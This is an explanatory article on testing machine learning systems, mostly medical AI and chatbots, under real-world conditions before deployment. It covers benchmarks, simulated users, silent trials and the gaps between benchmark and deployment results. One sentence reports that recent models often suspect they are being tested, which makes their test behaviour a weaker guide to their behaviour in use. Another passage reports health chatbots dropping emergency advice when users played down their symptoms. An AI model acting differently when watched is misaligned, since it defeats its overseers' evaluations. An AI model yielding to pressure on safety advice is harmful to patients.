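# Real-world testing of machine learning systems before deployment, and who should take part

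## What counts as real-world testing?

Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote, as older software does. They now read X-rays, write software, steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. Developers test them before release, mostly by running them on stored questions with known answers. Real-world testing goes further than this, because developers or buyers try the program on live cases, with the people who would use it, or in the place where it would be used, before anyone depends on it. Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, which has the most experience with such trials.

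In a hypothetical example, a group of outpatient clinics is considering a tool that reads the notes a clinician types during a visit and shows a warning when the diagnosis or prescription looks wrong. The clinician can change the plan or dismiss the warning. The clinics want to know whether the tool would leave their patients better off, but they can't find that out from any single test.

### Models, systems and deployment

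The *model* is the trained program. In the clinics it is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which takes in the notes and produces a comment. The *system* is the model together with its surroundings: the screen where the warning appears, the link to patient records, the filters that block unsuitable output, and the tool's place in the visit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, makes much the same distinction, but its definition covers only the software, not people's work.

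Faults look different in a model than in a whole system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of made-up statements. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a system that can act through other software may pay out the wrong refund. In the clinics, the model could be right and the system could still fail because the warning appears after the patient has gone home. Conversely, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that a model of only moderate accuracy can be valuable if it safely decides who goes first for a scarce follow-up test.

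*Deployment* means putting a system into ordinary use, where people rely on its output. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on a model without real users or real consequences. A benchmark for the clinic tool might consist of 1,000 written case histories, each with an answer that a panel of doctors agreed on. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they let a buyer compare models on the same tasks. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

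A *real-world test*, broadly defined, is any test before general deployment that uses live cases, real users or the intended setting. Other definitions are narrower, and they disagree about what to leave out. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the law. This definition can cover a test in which staff never see the output, but not a study in which doctors work through made-up cases at a desk. *CIRCLE*, an evaluation framework by Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026), defines real-world testing by what happens when people use a system in everyday contexts, so a test with hidden output would hardly qualify. The broad definition includes both studies, but readers learn very little from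 the label "real-world" unless they also know which parts of the test were real.

### From benchmark to staged release

After the benchmark, the developer of the clinic tool might test it with *simulated users*, where a second language model plays a clinician, types notes and reacts to the warnings. Next, in a *user study*, actual clinicians try the tool on invented patients. In a *silent trial*, the tool runs on the day's real notes, but the staff don't see its output. In a *pilot*, a handful of clinicians see the warnings for a few weeks, mainly so that the developer can find faults. In a *randomised trial*, researchers randomly choose which clinicians get the tool and compare what happens to the patients of both groups. In a *staged release*, the developer then brings the tool to one clinic, later to five and later to all, and can reverse the rollout at each stage.

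| Test of the clinic tool | Cases | Users | Setting | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Stored or invented | None | Computer only | None |
| Simulated users | Invented | A language model in the role | Computer only | None |
| User study with invented cases | Invented | Real clinicians | Office or online | None for patients |
| Silent trial | Live | None: staff do not see the output | The clinics | None from the warnings |
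| Pilot | Live | A few real clinicians | The clinics | Real, for few patients |
| Randomised trial | Live | Real clinicians, with and without the tool | The clinics | Real, with a comparison |
| Staged release | Live | A growing number of clinicians | The clinics, in ordinary use | Real, for more patients at each stage |

Medical papers propose similar stages of testing. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, an article on choosing heart-rhythm drugs, describes six. Developers first check the model on stored data from its own source, then on data from other places and periods. Next come a silent trial, a small study of how clinicians use the tool, a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing, and surveillance after deployment. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* adds a decision after the pilot to expand,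 revise or stop, with the evidence needed for expansion set beforehand.

The tests are ordered by risk, with cheap tests that can't harm anyone first, so that the worst faults surface before any patient is exposed to them. However, few products go through every stage. HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reported a count by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by early December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from a planned start, and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. The count does not measure how many of the devices would fail such a trial.

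### Real people, invented cases

A user study is hard to place in the sequence of tests because its users are real but little else is. Having real users gives it a clear advantage over simulation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark for customer-service systems in which a language model normally plays the airline passenger or shopper. The paper compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using the same service system. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the system made a mistake, they quietly changed course where people pushed back. The system therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers. On an index of likeness to human users from 0 to 100, the best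 simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people measured against another scored 92.7.

Yet the people in that experiment were acting too. Zhou and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and gave each a part to play, such as a customer who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The instructions also specified what the customer wanted and under which constraints, which real customers have to work out for themselves, sometimes halfway through the conversation. The experiment compares simulated customers with people playing customers, so it leaves open how much those people differ from customers with their own money at stake.

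Tests with invented patients have the same defect. Whoever wrote the case has already chosen the facts that matter, but in a real visit the clinician may never ask the question that would reveal them. No other patients are waiting, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Participants may take more care than usual because someone is watching, or less because nothing is at stake, so we can't tell in which direction the results are biased.

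The user study does capture how people react to the tool. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, which surveys decision tools for clinicians, treats closeness to the real setting as a matter of degree. It holds that the best predictor of whether a tool will carry over into practice is whether people have to respond to it during the evaluation. A study with invented patients ranks above a silent trial on that criterion but below it on the realism of the cases. A good result in one is therefore no substitute for the other, and a tool can do well in both and still disappoint when clinicians use it on real patients with the warnings switched on.

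### Some statistics

Suppose the clinics switch the tool on and find treatment errors in 10% of visits, down from 15% the year before. The tool may have caused the drop, but the clinics may also have hired better staff or seen patients with simpler complaints that year. A *comparison group* of clinicians who work without the tool over the same period accounts for changes that affect everyone. The comparison can still mislead if the most conscientious clinicians volunteered for the tool. *Randomisation* assigns the tool by chance, so the two groups differ at the outset only by luck, and statistics can estimate how much those chance differences could affect the result.

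Studies usually express that estimate as a *confidence interval*. If errors occurred in 100 of 1,000 visits with the tool and 150 of 1,000 without it, the difference is 5 percentage points, but another 2,000 visits would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. Here it runs from about 2 to 8 points. With 100 visits in each group and the same error rates, it would run from about −4 to 14, which is compatible with a large benefit but also with some harm. This is why *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) counts adequate "power", enough data to detect the effect in question, among the first things to ask about a study. The calculation also assumes that visits are independent of each other. If one clinician's habits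 affect hundreds of visits, the true uncertainty is larger.

Many medical trials report an *odds ratio*. The odds of an error are the number of visits with an error divided by the number without one. With the tool, the odds are 100/900, or 0.11, and without it they are 150/850, or 0.18. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.63. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer errors with the tool. The error rate fell from 15% to 10%, which is a drop of 33%, not the 37% that a ratio of 0.63 might suggest. The two figures are nearly equal for rare events but can differ widely for common ones. A fall from 75% to 50% is also a drop of a third, but its odds ratio is 0.33, which could be misread as a 67% drop.

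The *AUC*, or "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the problem than to a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not determine how high a score should trigger a warning, and a model with a good AUC can still work poorly for staff. Suppose 10 visits in 1,000 contain a serious error, and the tool catches 8 of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the other 990. Clinicians would see 107 warnings, of which 99 were false. The AUC cannot show whether they would still be reading the warnings by the end of the month.

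A study can be randomised or realistic without being both. Researchers who study general-purpose AI often run uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have, for instance, only the internet. Such a study can assign participants at random and still give them set tasks in a laboratory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which offers 33 guidelines for this work, notes that the field does not yet have common standards or a shared vocabulary.

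### Effects beyond the output

Two papers from 2025 raised the further question of what a test should look for. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) sorted the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are the immediate outputs, such as a correct or incorrect warning. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of use, such as clinicians ordering more tests or no longer checking doses themselves. Third-order effects are broader changes in society, such as a shift in what health systems hire clinicians to do. They argued that benchmarks measure only first-order effects, and that their biggest weakness is that they cannot account for how people interpret an output and act on it.

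The proposed remedy is field testing with hundreds or thousands of people, who use a system over days or weeks while researchers collect logs, surveys and accounts of what the participants did next. The proposal includes random assignment, blinding (keeping participants unaware of which version they have), and the protections required for research on human subjects.

Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar position from a practical perspective in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, a University of Michigan white paper. They argue that benchmark scores may not match what users care about, and that benchmarks can miss failures that arise only in a particular workplace. An error also does more damage when the system drafts a decision that a person merely confirms than when its output is one piece of evidence among many. They would judge a diagnostic tool by its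 accuracy and by results such as hospital readmissions and costs, and compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it.

Both papers argue a case and report no trials. Their case against relying on benchmarks alone is persuasive, but the testing they propose is less "real-world" than its name suggests. *Reality Check* places its field testing in what it calls a simulated sandbox, under semi-controlled conditions, which is closer to the user study in the table than to the pilot. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) extends the idea with remote panels and stand-in tasks for high-stakes risks. It compares most current AI evaluation to a clinical trial and calls for something more like epidemiology, the study of health across whole populations. The comparison makes current practice sound better than it is, because benchmarks, unlike clinical trials, have no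 human participants. Some advocates also have a stake in the outcome. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote *Reality Check*, founded a company that builds infrastructure for such evaluations, according to the note to *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, an opinion piece by Chowdhury and Kumar.

Schwartz and colleagues, who advocate real-world testing, acknowledge in *Reality Check* that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically add up to findings about society. *CIRCLE*, a later framework from the same group, notes that real-world evidence is slower and more expensive to collect than benchmark scores. Tests that must finish before deployment can also miss effects that appear slowly. A six-month test in a few clinics can show whether clinicians prescribe differently with the tool, but it would take years to find out whether those who trained with it become less able to work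 without it, and by then the tool would be in general use.

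## What do real users reveal that benchmarks miss?

Anyone who uses a benchmark score to predict a system's usefulness assumes that people will ask the right question and act on the right answer. This assumption matters a great deal for medical advice because many people now ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

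### A study of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well large language models (LLMs) help people decide what medical care they need. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten invented cases, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose the health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

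Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group with no assigned model. Participants with a model could send it as many messages as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

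| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

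On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that participants with a model had (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Even so, these figures imply that the control group succeeded in no more than about 48% of cases.

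The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. About 43% of all answers were right, where random guessing would give 20%, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

The study's best-known result, the drop from 95% to 34%, is about naming conditions. For a patient with a dangerous headache, going to the right place matters more than knowing what the headache is called. The models alone chose the right service only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who gave them every detail and followed their advice exactly would still often have gone to the wrong one. Better communication could have closed most of the gap in naming conditions, but choosing the right service also required better models.

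### Where the correct answers went

The first problem was that participants often left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of case and model. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and participants mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The case descriptions deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to mention. Patients face the same problem in a real consultation, but the doctor asks them questions.

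The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another participant received part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Overall, a relevant condition came up in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Llama 3 scored best when tested alone and Command R+ scored worst. But Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the confidence intervals overlap.

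Participants then discarded many of the correct suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, and 38.7% were correct. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

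Some of this is due to the system's design, not to careless users. When a chatbot offers two or three possibilities, most of them wrong, a layperson will find it hard to choose between them. Even with the same underlying model, the system could have asked more questions or ended with one clear recommendation.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a standard benchmark would have predicted the result. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the ten cases, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. But high exam scores on a topic did not correspond to good results for participants on the matching case. In several instances, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the participants who used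 it answered correctly.

In a second check, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge, consulted each of the three models, and then answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%, which made the models look considerably more helpful than they were.

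The simulation also got wrong which cases were hard, which makes its exaggeration harder to correct. The researchers fitted a line to the two sets of scores, case by case. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one case than on another, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of service, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which indicates little or no relationship. With only ten cases per model, these slopes are imprecise. The interval for naming conditions with Command R+ runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The simulated patients were also far too alike. For the choice of service, the ten runs were either all right or all wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model.

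The problem extends beyond medicine. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people alone, models alone and people working with models on benchmark questions. Large differences between two models' benchmark scores could become much smaller once people used the models. *ChatBench* also used the scores of people alone and the model alone to predict how people with a model would do on each question. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.55 when people first attempted the question themselves and 0.63 when they went straight to the model, so the two scores together accounted for only 30% to 40% of the variation in results.

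### Splitting the gap into parts

A developer who wants to shrink this gap needs to know which part of it is largest. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, proposed a way to find out and tried it on the data from Bean and colleagues. They define the *evaluation–deployment gap* as the difference between a system's performance in deployment, R_D, and its performance on the benchmark, R_B. Their idea is to write the gap as a sum with one term for each assumption that holds in the benchmark and fails in use:

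R_D − R_B ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

To estimate the terms, they start from the benchmark and make it more realistic one step at a time.

| Who writes, and who decides | Relevant condition named | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor describes the case in full, and the model answers | 95% | |
| A patient describes it in a single message, and the model answers | 83% | 12 points |
| Patient and model exchange several messages, and the model answers | 64% | 19 points |
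| Patient and model exchange several messages, and the patient answers | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues call the first two losses failures of *task assumptions*. Task assumptions concern the conversation itself, so researchers can test them by comparing real conversations with those in the benchmark. The last loss comes from an *outcome assumption*, in this case that the patient will adopt the model's conclusion. Testing it requires data on what people do after the conversation. By this count, task assumptions account for 31 of the 61 points and the outcome assumption for 30.

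The individual figures depend on the order of the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor's wording spread over several messages would have scored 90%. If the conversation step came first, it would lower the score by 5 points, and patients' wording would then lower it by 26. The total drop would still be 31 points, but a developer would now worry about how patients phrase things instead of about long conversations. The order matters because the two problems interact. A vague first message does less harm if the model's next message is a question about what is missing, and more harm if the model builds on its first guess.

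The even split between the two kinds of assumption also depends on the order of the steps. In the last step, final answers were correct about 53% as often as the models' answers (34 divided by 64). If the same ratio had applied to the models' answers to the full, doctor-written cases, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50% in that step alone. The human decision would then account for about 45 points and the two task assumptions together for only 16. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters and offer the decomposition as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first. The finding that benchmarks cannot measure about half of the gap should therefore be treated as a rough estimate.

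The argument that a benchmark cannot close the last part of the gap is more certain than the number. Designers can replace doctors' summaries with real patients' messages, misspellings included, and add further turns, but they cannot include the decision a person makes after reading the answer, because that decision isn't in the conversation. Similarly, the clinics from the earlier example could build an excellent benchmark from their clinicians' notes and still not know whether those clinicians would change a prescription when the warning appeared.

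Simulated decision-makers don't solve this problem, since someone would first have to show that they decide as people do. A developer can instead measure once how often people follow the advice. If nearly everyone does, the quality of the advice is a fair guide to the quality of the decisions. The developer can also change the system, for example by adding reminders, so that more people follow the advice.

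Raman and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish their assumptions in a short form called a *BenchmarkCard*. It records who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether they involve one message or several, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what the score measures. A hospital or company then marks which of these assumptions hold in its own setting. For a medical chatbot based on the cases from Bean and colleagues, almost none would hold, because patients rather than doctors write the messages, the conversation has several turns, and the patient makes the decision. The hospital or company would next collect some real conversations to test the task assumptions, rank the outcome assumptions by importance, and run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important ones.

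One objection is cost. Raman and colleagues reply that a few samples from the intended setting are enough to test task assumptions. That may be true for large differences, but studying what people do is the expensive part, and the cards don't make it any cheaper. They could at least stop a buyer from mistaking an exam score for evidence about patients. The proposal is untested, though, and its worked example rests on a single study. The participants in that study acted out invented cases, so its 34% is only an estimate of performance in deployment.

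### What simulated users are good for

Developers rely heavily on simulated users, even though they are poor predictors of how a system will perform with real ones. In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a system built on GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Differences in how the customers wrote explain part of the gap. Very short messages made up 29% of what people sent, but only 1% of what GPT-4o sent when it played the customer. GPT-4o was also polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

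Attempts to make the simulators more human had little success. Zhou and colleagues gave one simulator new instructions based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or humanlike behaviour erred in the opposite direction, and the service system did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the instructions for their role. Because simulators can err in either direction, a developer can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

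Simulation is still fast and repeatable, so Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulated users to compare many versions of a system. People should then complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. Developers should report whether the ranking of the versions stays the same.

Simulated users can also find faults. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use through WhatsApp. A language model played the users, after local staff had checked the users' language, worries and constraints against real conversations. Simulated users are too agreeable by default, so the researchers had to tell them to push back and to play down their symptoms.

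The chatbots often recognised an emergency, then withdrew their advice when the user made light of it, even though the user had said nothing new about the symptoms. One agreed that reduced movements of the baby at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" after the user remarked that babies sleep a lot. This happened with both general-purpose models and one trained for medicine. A single example like this justifies a repair before launch, whether or not the simulated user was typical. The simulation cannot show how many real users would talk a chatbot out of its advice, or how many would go to hospital anyway. The first two authors also work for UserTrace, the company behind the method, so they have an interest in its success.

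### Do newer models close the gap?

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and today's chatbots are much stronger. Exam scores have little room left to rise. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that a Gemini model answered 97.4% of US licensing questions correctly. But the 2024 models could already identify most of the conditions, and their exam scores did not predict the results with participants. Bean and colleagues thought it was unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. Studies with newer models have had mixed results.

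Some of the early losses seem avoidable. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study by Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users each described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. In one version the user led the conversation, as with ordinary consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user, or at least kept the conversation going for several turns, before listing possible diagnoses. Breda and colleagues compared the lists with diagnoses that participants said they had received from a clinician. The four versions that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version, and their top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in roughly three-quarters of cases.

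These people had real symptoms and used their own words, so the study covers the first two steps of the decomposition under better conditions than a role-play. It does not cover the third step, because it measured the chatbot's list, not what people did with it. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have reported it wrongly.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, focused more on the user's side. It randomly assigned people with an upcoming appointment to either a plain chatbot or one given detailed instructions for preparing them. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the conversation, 73.8% of respondents who used the instructed chatbot felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians who did not know the study design also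 rated the instructed chatbot's conversations as more complete.

However, both groups had a chatbot, so we can't tell from the study whether either version was better than a search engine, which the 2024 models were not. The analysis also included only 802 of the 5,960 people the researchers had randomised, mostly because the others never started a conversation. Losing that many people can weaken the protection against bias that randomisation gives.

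The newest models still have trouble at the start of a conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models available in July 2026 on four cases that began with a vague message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of the 12 case-model pairs, the first reply offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced that number to zero.

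The instruction changed the order of the conversation more than its content. In one case, a patient with diabetes had skipped insulin, which can be life-threatening, but thought the problem was food poisoning. When the researchers used a simulated patient who revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models recognised the danger. The test was very small and had no human participants, but it suggests that the models' lack of medical knowledge is no longer the main obstacle.

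Two biology studies compare people with and without newer models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%, so people can benefit from a capable model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory, where they carried out procedures by hand. Access to models helped them grow cells but did not increase the share who completed the main sequence of tasks. Few people in either group finished the sequence, so the study could have missed a real effect. The paper still concludes that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people.

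None of these studies repeats the experiment by Bean and colleagues with a current model, so the exact figures from 2024 should not be applied to today's chatbots. A system that interviews its users would probably lose less in the first two steps. We still don't know whether people make better decisions about where to seek care with today's chatbots than with a search engine. Finding out would require a comparison group without a chatbot and, eventually, trials with real patients.

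### When benchmarks underestimate

Benchmarks can underrate a system as well as overrate it. The customer-service benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used counts a task as successful only if the database ends in exactly the expected state. Of the conversations that failed this test, human customers judged 70.6% successful. In some of these, the system may have found another acceptable solution or refused a request that company policy did not allow. Any benchmark that accepts only one end state can penalise a system this way, and the risk grows as the work becomes more open-ended.

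The customers' verdicts could also be wrong, because they couldn't see the database. A polite system that booked the wrong flight might have satisfied them. They were also wholly or partly dissatisfied with 33% of the conversations that passed the rule. Tan and colleagues found a similar split in medicine, where clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with participants' ratings. Users can report whether an answer was clear and helpful, but they may not be able to tell whether it was correct, so a test needs both users' ratings and a separate check for correctness.

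A benchmark can also underrate a model by testing it without the rest of the system it would be used in. Breda and colleagues obtained very different accuracy from the same model by changing its instructions, so a developer who tested only the plain version would have underestimated how well it could diagnose. People can also make up for a model's faults. Some participants in the study by Bean and colleagues steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and in the computer-based biology study, novices with a model outscored the model alone on some of the benchmarks.

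The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This makes their behaviour in a test a weaker guide to their behaviour in use, whether the test results are flattering or harsh.

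## What can be learned before anyone relies on the system?

Benchmarks and simulated users don't test a system in the setting where people will use it. A silent trial, which hides the output from staff, reproduces much of that setting without putting anyone at risk. Silent trials mostly reveal faults in the data and the model, while pilots reveal faults in how the system fits people's work.

### How a silent trial works

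A silent trial begins by connecting the model to live data, which takes more work than running it on stored files. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford's health system did this for 12 models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. The researchers had trained the models on a research database, whose records come from the hospital's live system after several rounds of conversion. For the trial, they wrote software that fetched the same information directly from the live system whenever a clinician signed an order for a test.

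The software stored each prediction with the time and the patient's identifier, and showed the clinician nothing. The researchers then had to wait for the true outcome. A blood test result usually takes hours, but checking a prediction of whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days takes at least a month. A second program looked up each outcome in the records and attached it to the stored prediction. The researchers could then compare the model's score on live data with its score on stored data and look for the cause of any difference.

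All 12 models did worse on live cases. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, fell by 0.01 to 0.08, with the largest drop in the sodium model, from 0.79 to 0.71. Corbin and colleagues suggest several causes. Patients or medical practice may have changed since the training data, which ended in 2021. The conversion between the two databases was imperfect. And some facts that seemed, in the stored data, to be available at the time of prediction were not yet in the live system. For example, a diagnosis might carry Monday's date although a clerk entered it on Thursday. A test on stored data can't reveal this last problem, because by then the records are complete.

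Five weeks of predictions for tens of thousands of patients cost less than $300 in cloud services. Staff cost more, because the hospital needs engineers who know its records system, data scientists who can interpret the results, and people to keep the connection secure.

Waiting for the outcome would be the hardest step for the outpatient clinics with the warning tool. A blood test result appears in a patient's record as a number, but no entry shows that a diagnosis was wrong. The clinics would have to pay doctors to read a sample of visits and judge both the clinician's plan and the tool's hidden warning.

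### A model that flagged every kidney

A children's hospital in Toronto found a much larger drop. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve without treatment and others need surgery. Doctors usually scan these children every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radioactive tracers or catheters. The researchers wanted the model to predict from an ultrasound scan which kidneys would need surgery, so that children who didn't need it could avoid the invasive tests.

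On stored scans, the model had an AUC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on new patients while the clinical team, who did not see the predictions, treated the children as usual. This first silent trial covered 523 kidney scans from 150 children. The AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen beforehand, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. Its *sensitivity*, the share of obstructed kidneys that it flagged, was therefore 100%, and its *specificity*, the share of unobstructed kidneys that it did not flag, was zero.

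The researchers found three differences between the old scans and the new ones. The children in the new scans were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. The right kidney accounted for 42% of the obstructed cases, up from 36%. The old images were JPEG files, a format that slightly alters an image to save space, while the new ones were PNG files, which leave the image unaltered.

| Test data | Change to the model or images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
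|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scans | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side of kidney added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Images saved as JPEG | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| First silent trial | Images saved as JPEG, age and side added | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | Images saved as JPEG, age and side added, model retrained on all earlier scans | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

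The file format accounts for nearly all of the recovery, although the paper's abstract attributes it to all three corrections. Adding the child's age and the side of the kidney as inputs raised the AUC by 0.01, and saving the images in the old format raised it by another 0.34. In the second silent trial, a version that used only the images did as well as the one in the table, with an AUC of 0.92. The researchers understandably tried the medical explanations first, but the main fault was a software setting. A benchmark drawn from the hospital's old files would not have exposed it, because those files shared the same format.

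The score of 0.85 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from the first trial's scans, which the researchers had used to find the repair, so it partly reflects fitting the model to those scans. The second trial, with 711 scans from 202 children, shows that the repair worked on new data.

The repaired model still raised many false alarms. The second trial included 75 scans of obstructed kidneys and 636 of unobstructed ones. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%, the model would have flagged about 366 scans, of which only 73, or one in five, were of obstructed kidneys. Doctors could have used it to rule out surgery for roughly 340 of the 636, but not to decide who needs an operation. Kwong and colleagues also checked that the model worked for different groups of patients, and its sensitivity for girls was 100%, though that figure is based on only six scans.

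Most silent trials of this kind have two limits. In this one, several scans often came from the same child, but the researchers analyzed them as independent, so the reported intervals understate the true uncertainty. They also counted a kidney as truly obstructed if the child had surgery, a decision that depends partly on the surgeon and the parents. Such a trial can show that a model agrees with what doctors later did, but if the doctors operated too often, a model that matched their decisions would still score well.

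### A recent trial in London

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses a child heart patient's first day of data to predict whether the child will stay in hospital for more than three days. Hospitals can use such predictions to plan beds. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of the model from January to June 2024. The model was right 88% of the time on stored data and 77.6% of the time in the silent trial, which covered 1,052 admissions.

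The error rate nearly doubled, from 12% on stored data to 22% in the silent test, so Rigny and colleagues are generous in describing the two sets of results as consistent. A different mix of patients explains little of the increase, since the model got worse at recognising both short stays (from 79% to 70%) and long stays (from 91% to 82%). The model may still be good enough for planning beds, where a wrong prediction is an inconvenience, but a manager who relied on the stored-data score would have kept too few beds in reserve.

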